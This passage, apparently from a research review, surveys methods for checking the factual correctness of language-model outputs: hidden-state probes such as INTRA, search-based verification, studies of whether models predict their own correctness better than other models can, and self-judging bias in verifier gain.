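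To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete more than 12,000 factual sentences. They then blocked the connections that carry information from the subject's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as an association error. Llama made 1,406 association errors and 7,381 other errors, and completed 3,506 sentences correctly.

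They trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Llama, association errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, association errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Association errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's completions about the subjects with the most-read Wikipedia pages, or about three in ten of its errors on those subjects, compared with 1% of its completions about the subjects with the least-read pages. A checker that works well on average could therefore do badly on the subjects people ask about most.

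One objection is that the sorting method partly determines the result. Cheang and colleagues selected errors in which information from the name flows as strongly as it does in correct answers, so these errors naturally resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this, and point out that the two also look alike when they disrupt other parts of the computation. But an AUROC of 0.69 is still clearly better than guessing, so the hidden states contain some information about truth. They also trained each probe on only 2,000 examples, and the experiment covered short completions by two fairly small models.

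*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), which predates this work, reports that before a model answers, a simple direction in its hidden states separates facts it will recall correctly from those it won't. Both findings can be right, because about five in six of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were of the kind that probes detect well. A probe would therefore score well on a test that pools all errors even if it missed many association errors. Tan and colleagues' probes also did worse on errors that a model repeats every time, though the drop was smaller.

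Cheang and colleagues recommend adding outside evidence for this reason. They also recommend reporting a checker's results separately for the two kinds of error.

### Errors inserted on purpose

Labeling natural errors takes a lot of work, since someone has to find them first. Inserting errors into correct text takes much less, as O'Neill and colleagues did by having a model add unsupported details to news summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such errors can find natural ones. For summaries, they used an existing dataset in which people had edited errors into the text. For the other two tasks, they changed the supplied information so that a previously correct response no longer matched it.

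The table shows F1 scores for finding responses with natural errors. The last column is for a checker that flags responses at random, at whatever rate gives it the best score.

| Task | Trained on natural errors | Trained on inserted errors | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

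Probes trained on inserted errors were worse on all three tasks, and on restaurant descriptions they did no better than random flagging. But they scored high, from 0.86 to 0.99, when CH-Wang and colleagues tested them on more inserted errors. A researcher who trained and tested a probe on inserted errors would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on a model's real mistakes.

The reverse test is closer to training a probe on a model's mistakes and then using it on text from elsewhere. Probes trained on natural errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on the inserted errors in conversations and restaurant descriptions, but only 0.17 on those in news summaries. The low score may be partly due to differences in how the two sets of annotators labelled the summaries. But the errors in the summaries were also the only inserted errors that people had written into the response itself, and a probe trained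 only on a model's mistakes may not recognise mistakes written by people.

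## Applying internal signals to claims of any origin

The probes in the previous section mostly take each claim together with the question or document behind it. Someone who comes across a sentence on the web often has neither. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how well a model's internal signals work without that context. Their checker takes one atomic claim, without its prompt, its author or any outside evidence, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. They had to leave out sampling methods such as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, because these need a prompt to run again.

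Many claims make no sense without their context, so Vazhentsev and colleagues had a Llama 3.3 model filter these out. From a set of claims about the musician Moby, it kept "Moby was born Richard Melville Hall" but dropped "He rose to international fame". It also dropped "The album Play came out in 1999", because other albums may have the same title. The filter removed 21% of the 66,721 claims, and more than half of the claims in two of the datasets. The results below don't cover such claims. A checker with access to the prompt, which asked for facts about Moby, could resolve "he" to Moby. Such access makes more claims checkable, whether or not it makes the verdicts more accurate.

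### Nine datasets and 18 methods

People wrote the claims in two of the nine datasets. AVeriTeC supplies 349 claims that fact-checkers judged supported or refuted, which leaves out the two verdicts that are hardest for systems. X-Fact supplies 1,131 claims in 25 languages.

The Cities, Companies and CounterFact datasets come from templates. In Cities, for example, the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" produces one true and one false sentence for each city.

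Language models wrote the other four datasets. Common Claims comes from GPT-3, and UHead comes from Mistral 7B's long answers about well-known subjects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote AC-PopQA and AC-WH. AC-PopQA consists of short answers about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, while AC-WH comes from long answers about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. After filtering, AC-WH has 36,427 of the 52,668 remaining claims, but each dataset counts equally in the averages.

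Eight of the 18 methods need no training. One is sequence probability, the probability the model assigns to the exact words of the claim. Another asks the model whether the claim is true, after showing it ten worked examples. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning and ends with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Nine methods use classifiers trained on labelled claims, including Azaria and Mitchell's probe, CH-Wang and colleagues' probe, and Vazhentsev and colleagues' INTRA. The remaining method gives the model five snippets from a Google search before asking it about the claim.

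The researchers ran these methods on three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). For comparison, they prompted the much larger GPT-4.1 without search.

### How INTRA works

INTRA first runs the model over the claim. For Llama, it puts the claim where the model's reply would normally go, after the instruction "Generate true statement", so the model processes every claim as if it were its own answer, regardless of who wrote it.

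The next step is to combine the hidden states of the claim's tokens. A plain average would give "the" as much weight as "Paris", so INTRA learns a list of numbers θ that scores each token. In a given layer, token i has the hidden state h_i and gets the weight

α_i = exp(θ · h_i) / Σ_k exp(θ · h_k)

The weights add up to 1. If three tokens score 0, 1 and 2, they get weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weighted average for layer l is

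H_l = Σ_i α_i h_i

A linear probe then converts each layer's average into a probability p_l that the claim is true. INTRA uses only the middle third of the layers (layers 11 to 22 in Llama).

These probabilities aren't directly comparable. One layer might give nearly every claim a score between 0.48 and 0.55, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 1. INTRA therefore applies quantile normalisation, q, which adjusts each score according to its rank so that all the layers have the same spread of scores. Finally, a regression learns how much weight β_l to give each layer:

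score = Σ_l β_l q(p_l) + b

where b is a constant. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on a separate part of AC-PopQA, using some of the claims to fit the probes and the rest to fit the regression.

Combining layers helped. With Llama, average AUROC was 74.4% for layer 16 alone and 77.7% for layers 11 to 22 combined. The first few layers reached only 65.3% and the last few 68.0%.

### Average accuracy

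The table gives AUROCs in percent, so random guessing scores 50. Each figure except GPT-4.1's is an average over the three small models. The second column of figures leaves out AC-PopQA, the source of INTRA's training data, and the third also leaves out the template datasets.

| Method | All nine datasets | Without AC-PopQA | Also without templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 68.8 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
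| Asking the model | 72.0 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| INTRA | 73.3 | 71.7 | 64.3 |
| Asking with search results | 77.5 | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 84.0 | 83.9 | 77.7 |

INTRA had the highest average of the methods that use a small model without search. It equalled the search-based method on Llama, at 77.7, but scored lower on Ministral (72.8 against 78.2) and Phi-4-mini (69.5 against 76.5). Three older probes also beat it on Phi-4-mini, with scores of 73.3, 73.1 and 70.0.

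INTRA's lead over asking the model depends on AC-PopQA, where the test claims involve different subjects and question templates from the training claims but are otherwise of the same kind. Without that dataset, asking does slightly better than INTRA. Asking is also at a disadvantage because a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE" allows only two scores, so many pairs of true and false claims will tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking.

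Probes often do much worse on new datasets because they learn quirks of their training data. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained an ordinary probe on Gemma 2 2B's answers to TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on PopQA. They then added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a new probe to predict whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length or style could no longer help the probe. The new probe did about as well on TriviaQA and reached 0.65 on PopQA, though some of the gain may come from reading a different token.

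More varied training data could also help INTRA. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized well.

### Results by origin

These are the AUROCs on each dataset. All columns except the last are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Origin | INTRA | Asking | Asking with search | GPT-4.1 |
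|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | People | 66.7 | 62.9 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact | People | 57.1 | 51.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Cities | Template | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Companies | Template | 93.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| CounterFact | Template | 79.1 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| Common Claims | GPT-3 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 80.3 |
| UHead | Mistral 7B | 66.4 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
| AC-WH | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
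| AC-PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 84.7 |

The Cities dataset is too easy for its scores to separate good methods from bad ones. Even sequence probability scored 95.8 on it. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers now design methods to suit the template datasets because they have used them so often, and that the claims may have leaked into models' training data. One older probe, introduced alongside Cities, scored 99.9 on it with Llama but only 56.3 on AC-WH and 51.6 on X-Fact.

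Model-written claims were easier to check without search than human-written ones. Llama averaged 57 on the two human-written datasets and 73 on the four model-written ones. GPT-4.1 wrote none of the claims but showed a similar gap (70 against 83), so the gap can't come only from models recognising their own text.

The gap probably has more to do with which claims ended up in the datasets. Fact-checkers chose to investigate the claims in AVeriTeC and X-Fact, presumably because people disputed them or couldn't easily tell whether they were true. The model-written claims are mostly simple factual statements about a person, place or thing. If people had written those and models had written the political claims, the gap might well have been reversed.

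The language of a claim also matters. Llama did hardly better than guessing on X-Fact when asked without search, and some models gave refusals or similar non-answers for up to 58% of non-English claims. INTRA, trained only on English claims, scored 57 to 59 across the three models. Only five of the languages had enough claims for separate results. INTRA was the best method in Georgian, at 64, while methods based on token probabilities were best in Indonesian, Romanian, Tamil and Portuguese. But Vazhentsev and colleagues picked each winner after seeing the scores and used a loose test of significance, so more data could change the order.

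To show how the methods handle rare subjects, AC-PopQA was divided into five groups by how many people read each subject's Wikipedia page. INTRA did significantly better than the other methods in every group. Sequence probability did badly on the least-read subjects and improved as readership rose, presumably because an obscure name is improbable whether the claim is true or false.

INTRA's success with rare subjects may not carry over to claims written by people. All the claims in AC-PopQA come from Llama, and its answers about obscure people are often guesses. A probe could do well there by learning to label claims about unfamiliar names as false. On a local history website, a probe that did this would reject true sentences by someone who knew the subject well.

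### What search adds and what it costs

Search raised Llama's AUROC only on AVeriTeC and X-Fact, by 11.5 and 21.4 points. With search, Llama did about equally well on human-written and model-written claims, averaging 74 and 72. This suggests Llama had trouble with the human-written claims mainly because it didn't know the facts. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a similar result, in which searching the web improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER's claims from Wikipedia.

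As in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, some of the gain on AVeriTeC and X-Fact may come from finding a published fact-check of the same claim. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study that found that fact-checks had leaked into the web evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset. But search also helped with claims that aren't disputed, raising Ministral's score on AC-PopQA from 64 to 76 and Phi-4-mini's from 63 to 78.

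Internal checks are far cheaper. Vazhentsev and colleagues timed each method with Ministral on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Method | Average time per claim |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 30 ms |
| INTRA | 56 ms |
| Asking the model | 250 ms |
| Asking with search results | 950 ms |

The paper reports that INTRA takes about a twentieth as long as asking a model with search, though the times it gives put the ratio at about 17. Much of the time saved comes from not writing out a verdict, since asking without search still takes more than four times as long as INTRA.

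More thorough searching takes more resources, but how much depends a lot on the system's design. SAFE makes eight model calls and five Google searches to check one relevant claim, according to *EAVer* (2026). *EAVer*'s own system averages 3.14 searches per text, about 80% fewer than whichever earlier system in its comparison used the fewest searches.

A checker could also run INTRA on every claim and search only when the score is neither high nor low. If it searched for 30% of claims, the average time per claim would be about 340 ms. The checker would still miss false claims that INTRA confidently scores as true.

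Those could include claims about anything that changed after the model's training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models they tested were trained, such as which club a footballer plays for. Search raised accuracy at checking claims about these facts by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. But even with search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. The model had searched once and opened none of the 18 results.

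Citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that models checking references from memory make more mistakes on papers published after their training. But *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models can often judge claims from newly published fact-checks because the underlying facts, such as a long-standing policy, are old.

AUROC also doesn't measure how often a model would decline to give a verdict if allowed to. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) gave 500 AVeriTeC claims to Llama 3.1 8B without evidence and let it answer "not enough evidence". It gave that answer for 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% when a fact-checking system supplied evidence.

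### Llama's claims and other models' claims

Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and judged claims in Vazhentsev and colleagues' data, so we can look for signs that it checks its own claims better. With Llama, INTRA scored 73.5 on AC-WH, which Llama wrote, compared with 66.4 on UHead and 75.0 on Common Claims, which other models wrote. Its 89.3 on AC-PopQA, which Llama also wrote, isn't a fair comparison because of the training data. When simply asked whether claims were true, Llama averaged 73.3 on its own two datasets and 73.6 on the other two.

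These averages could hide an advantage if Llama's claims were harder. Comparing judges on the same claims avoids this problem. If Llama had a special advantage in detecting its own errors, its lead over Ministral and Phi-4-mini should be larger on its own claims than on other models' claims. The table shows Llama's lead over the average of the other two judges, in AUROC points.

| Dataset | Author | Lead with INTRA | Lead when asked | Lead with sequence probability |
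|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| AC-WH | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| UHead | Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Common Claims | GPT-3 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

With INTRA, Llama's lead was smaller on its own claims. When asked, it led by 9.3 points on both its own claims and Mistral's, and by much less on GPT-3's. Llama seems to be the best of the three judges in general, with no consistent extra advantage on text it wrote.

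This is still weak evidence about authorship, because the datasets differ in many other ways. UHead covers well-known subjects and AC-WH covers obscure ones. One judge may also have more knowledge of a particular subject than another, so its lead can change from one dataset to the next regardless of who wrote the claims. And the false claims in Llama's datasets are all Llama's own mistakes, which may make them especially hard for Llama to detect.

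A larger Llama model decided which AC-WH claims were true, so its mistakes could favour a judge from the same family. The larger model also rewrote the answers in AC-PopQA as full sentences, so the judges didn't see exactly what Llama 3.1 8B had written. To separate the effect of authorship from the effects of subject and difficulty, researchers would need to have several models answer the same questions, then test how well signals from each model predict which answers are right.

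## Does a model predict its own correctness better than another model can?

Xiao and colleagues made a comparison that Vazhentsev and colleagues' data can't provide. They had several models answer the same questions, graded the answers, and trained each model to predict which answers were right, both its own and the other models'. If a model has privileged knowledge of its own errors, it should predict its own results better than another equally trained model can.

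### Two large models predict each other

The main test used Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which have the same number of layers and the same hidden state length. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The models wrote full answers, usually about a paragraph long, and a separate model with the answer key graded them. Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 graded questions and tested on about 3,500 new ones.

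In one version, the predictor's input was only the question and the name of the model that would answer it. In the other, the input also included the answer.

| Whose answers | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
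| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

The question-only accuracies mean very little, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right and always predicting "right" would therefore have higher accuracy than both trained predictors. But the AUROCs show that the predictors learned something about which questions Llama would miss, and that Qwen learned about as much as Llama did.

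When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's higher accuracy on the questions themselves (83.5% on MMLU). A predictor that can produce the correct answer can spot a mistake without any information about the model that made it.

Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions cancels out Qwen's greater ability. When the predictors saw only the question, the self-predictions averaged 0.755 and the cross-predictions 0.743. When they also saw the answer, the averages were 0.813 and 0.830. Smaller models show the same pattern. In two pairs, self-prediction was better by 0.005 and 0.009 with the question only, and in the one pair with AUROCs for both versions, it was worse by 0.014 when the predictors also saw the answer. Differences this small could easily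 be chance, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

The training itself might hide such information, so Xiao and colleagues also had five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters predict their own and one another's correctness without that training. The AUROC averaged 0.685 for a model's own answers and 0.694 for other models' answers. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for all five models, and it did slightly worse on its own answers than on any other model's. Mistral 7B was the exception, scoring 0.633 on its own answers and close to 0.5 on the rest.

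*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence, measured by asking it 20 times, predicts its correctness better than classifiers that read only text, such as the question and the model's reasoning. The classifiers did about as well or better on three of six benchmarks.

### Learning from other models' records

If another model can predict a model's errors as well as the model itself can, a checker can train one predictor for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On Llama 3 70B's answers, the trained predictor reached an AUROC of 0.849 and a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True).

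That comparison reflects training more than self-knowledge, since nobody had trained Llama to judge its answers. A fairer comparison is between two versions of Qwen3 8B predicting its own correctness. The version trained only on its own record scored 0.835, and the version trained on all eight records scored 0.867. But the second version was also trained on eight times as many examples, so the result shows that other models' records are useful, but not that they are better than a model's own.

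The general predictor also worked on models that weren't in its training data. It scored 0.876 on answers by Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.643 for that model's own P(True) and 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's record. On the stronger Qwen3 32B, its lead over P(True) was much smaller, 0.877 to 0.861. An outside predictor may therefore add less when the model being checked already judges its own answers well.

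Most of what the predictor learned applied across models. Xiao and colleagues trained one version on only the question and the chosen option, then another without the name of the model that had answered, and the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Including the full wording of the answer helped more, perhaps because models phrase things differently when their confidence is low.

The predictor transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. When trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.896, as good as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. It ranked the answers equally well, but its probabilities were less accurate. Adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the calibration error to 0.031. A fact-checker who only needs to decide which answers to look up first could skip this adjustment.

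### How agreement can hide private information

Ashuach and colleagues accept that outside predictors do as well on ordinary test sets, but argue that this doesn't rule out privileged knowledge. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). Their probes read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

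On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own hidden states usually predicted that model's correctness no better than a probe on another model's hidden states. Gemma's hidden states had a small advantage in predicting whether its own factual answers were correct. But in most of the factual tests, they were also the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better in general.

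The trouble with these comparisons is that models tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose that two models answer 1,000 questions with these results:

| | Other model right | Other model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model right** | 500 | 100 |
| **Target model wrong** | 100 | 300 |

The two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions, about the rate that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions. Someone who knew only the other model's results, and predicted the same for the target, would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.79.

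A probe on the other model's hidden states isn't given that model's results, but any sign in those states that the model will succeed helps the probe in the same way.

On the 200 questions where the models differ, copying the other model's result always gives the wrong prediction, so Ashuach and colleagues also compared the probes on such questions alone. They trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on such questions could learn to predict the opposite of what the other model's hidden states indicate.

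### A small advantage on facts and none in mathematics

On the questions where the models differed, a model's own hidden states predicted its factual answers better than another model's did. This held for all three models on all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues summarise the advantage as about 5%, but this is not a gain of five AUROC points. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

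share = (AUROC_own − AUROC_other) / (1 − AUROC_other)

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the model's own probe scores 0.53, the gain is 0.03 and the share is 6%. The actual gains, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. These gains come from a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3 32B as a possible outside source, which left seven of the nine statistically significant.

The AUROCs can be calculated from each gain and its share of the distance to a perfect score. The models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where guessing gives 0.5. On the full factual test sets, they scored roughly 0.74 to 0.80. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the gains to between 0.03 and 0.08, but the scores still don't reach 0.6. So the private information seems to be real, but it would help a checker very little on the questions where it shows up.

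Even these gains may overstate how much a model's own hidden states reveal. If the outside probe has learned to detect signs that the other model will succeed, those signs will mislead it on every question in this set. Suppose both probes would score 0.53 using only the question's subject and difficulty, but the misleading signs lower the outside probe's score to 0.50. The model's own probe would then lead by 0.03 without using any private information about its model. The result would still be evidence that hidden states contain private information, but about the other model.

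Ashuach and colleagues consider another objection, that questions on which models differ are simply harder. They reply that harder questions should hurt both probes equally, but the outside probe's performance fell more.

On the mathematics datasets MATH and GSM1K, models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. The outside probes were slightly better for every model on MATH, with more than 2,500 questions in each comparison. On GSM1K, they were often much better, but each comparison had only 142 to 216 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

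A likely reason is that most of a maths problem's difficulty is apparent from its text, so any model can tell how many steps it needs. Whether a model knows who won a certain award depends on what that model learned in training, which can't be determined from the question. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there, as expected if it came from the model retrieving the fact.

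Much of what these probes detect is still fairly crude. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, which no longer showed what was being asked. On the factual datasets, probes on these lists kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance, evidently because they had learned which subjects the model tends to get right.

### Fitting the two results together

Xiao et al. and Ashuach et al. reach opposite conclusions about whether privileged knowledge exists, but their data don't conflict much. Both find that, on an ordinary mix of questions, another model predicts a model's correctness about as well as the model itself does.

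A small private signal would also be very hard to detect on such a mix. In the example with 1,000 questions, the target gets 600 right and 400 wrong, which gives 240,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Only 10,000 of those pairs, or 4%, have both questions from the set where the models differ. A gain of 0.03 on those pairs raises the overall AUROC by about 0.001. The signal could help on other pairs too, but Xiao and colleagues would have struggled to distinguish even a gain several times larger from chance. The slight lead for self-prediction in their question-only tests is compatible with a weak private signal but doesn't prove one.

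MMLU also mixes factual recall with calculation and reasoning, so any advantage limited to facts would shrink further. The main test by Xiao and colleagues also used models about ten times as large as those Ashuach and colleagues studied.

For choosing a checker, the predictor's strength and training examples matter far more than whether it is the model being checked. The main practical reason to use a model's own hidden states is that doing so takes little compute.

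### Predicting an error and checking an answer

A probe that reads only the question predicts whether the model will answer correctly, as P(IK) does. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Canberra" on one try and "Sydney" on the next. A question-only probe gives both answers the same score, so it can't show which one is wrong. *No Answer Needed* (2025) also distinguishes predicting correctness in advance from judging the truth of a complete statement, as most earlier probes did.

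*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates question difficulty from answer correctness by comparing answers both across questions and within a question. A probe can do well across questions by recognising hard ones, but difficulty doesn't help it tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, before it had stated any answer, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but they could still be used to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

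In *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running small models on local devices, the hidden state also predicted correctness better after the answer than after the question alone.

The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found therefore applies only to predictions made before the model answers. Privileged knowledge could be greater afterward, when the hidden states also reflect how the model arrived at its answer. But seeing the answer also helps another model predict whether it is correct, and in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, it helped the other model more.

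### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Other researchers have tested whether models have privileged knowledge that helps them predict their own behaviour, and the results are more mixed. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would do. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the continuation first.

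They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

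The advantage disappeared on other tasks. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a user's hint or challenge would sway its answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. Models also couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its own behavior by silently working out its answer and then identifying the feature, which would be feasible for one word but not for a whole story.

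*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two differ in training data or design. *Can LLMs Introspect?* counts silently working out an answer as privileged access, but not as evidence that the model is monitoring its own internal states. It also shows that a test can easily give a false positive. In an earlier study, models appeared to report whether their own memory ("Paris") or a false statement in the prompt ("Rome") had more influence inside them, but classifiers that saw only basic representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or better.

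More recently, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can explain their decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removed.

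They then replaced the explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The original model's explanations removed more errors in all five model families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Like the 5% in Ashuach and colleagues' study, this is a share of the remaining errors. If the predictor is wrong 30% of the time without an explanation, a lead of three points means about one more correct prediction in 100. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that a model has privileged access to how it tends to behave, but that this ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks.

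Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage when they studied odd behaviour in realistic conversations. Models had to predict whether an edit to the conversation would change what they had done. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 tries, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

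Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on nearly 24,000 such predictions about itself and as many about the other. Neither predicted itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, did about as well from reading the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues note that other researchers found that the same two models predicted themselves better on a narrower task, where the only edit was to remove a planted hint. They suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more training data to appear across a wider range of behaviour.

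In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave in new tests. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same records, and its predictions correlated more strongly with what the models did (0.28 on average) than the models' own predictions did (0.19).

Even the positive results wouldn't necessarily help with fact-checking. A model can predict its own answer by working it out, but as Binder and colleagues point out, whether the answer is true depends on facts the model can't access directly. A model could correctly predict that it would name Sydney as Australia's capital, but it would still need to have the information that the capital is Canberra to detect the mistake.

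## Do models judge their own answers better than other models' answers?

The predictors in the previous section gave each answer a probability of being right. In everyday use, people more often show a model an answer and ask whether it is right. Lu and colleagues asked models for such judgments on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison used 21 chat and reasoning models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek), and they added 16 pretrained models to study the effects of later training. Each model judged its own answers, answers from its own family, and answers from the other families.

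The prompt described the judge as a teacher marking a student's answer. The judge reasoned step by step, then wrote "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt did not say which model had written the answer, so a judge could favour its own answers only because of their content.

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges overall. But they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own model families than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

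Some of the "cross-family" judging is between closely related models, which probably makes the advantage of an outside judge look smaller than it is. The DeepSeek models in the test are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as different families although the same company made both.

### Verifier gain

To measure how useful a judge is, Lu and colleagues compare the answers it accepts with all the answers it saw. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are right (the judge's precision) minus the share of all answers that are right:

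gain = aR / (aR + (1 − a)F) − a

where a is the solver's accuracy, R is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F is its false acceptance rate. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers. The gain then depends on how many of the 40 wrong answers it lets through.

| False acceptance rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
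|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54 | 24 | 69% | 9 points |
| 30% | 54 | 12 | 82% | 22 points |

Gains were smallest when models judged themselves, slightly larger within a family and largest across families.

Lu and colleagues use the gain to predict the result of letting a solver retry until the judge accepts an answer. They tested this with 12 models and up to nine attempts per problem, and the results broadly matched the predictions. The formula can still overestimate the improvement from retrying. If the solver in the example gets the same 40 problems wrong on every try, its accuracy will stay at 60% however good the judge is. Someone who discards the rejected answers instead of retrying gets the full gain, because the accuracy of the remaining answers is the judge's precision.

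Gains in the three settings are not directly comparable because less accurate solvers have more room to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, while one that is right 50% of the time can gain up to 50. When a strong model judges itself, the solver is also strong and has little room to improve, but many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker. This difference could explain part of the cross-family advantage.

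False acceptance rates depend on how obvious the errors are, though not on room for improvement. Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers were easier to judge, and most models from other families that a strong judge evaluates are weaker than the judge.

### Errors that survived a first check

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason the strongest models gain so little from judging themselves. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, for example by writing "let me verify" or "wait" and then correcting a mistake. A second check would then add less.

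Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 problems wrong and can spot 20 of those mistakes on review. If it reviews its answers only after finishing, it accepts 10 of the 30 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 33%. If it reviews them while solving, it corrects the 20 before giving its final answers. The remaining 10 are the ones it can't spot, so a second review may accept them all, a false acceptance rate of 100%. The rate can rise this way even though the model has become more accurate and no more biased toward its own work. An outside judge can still help because it may spot different mistakes.

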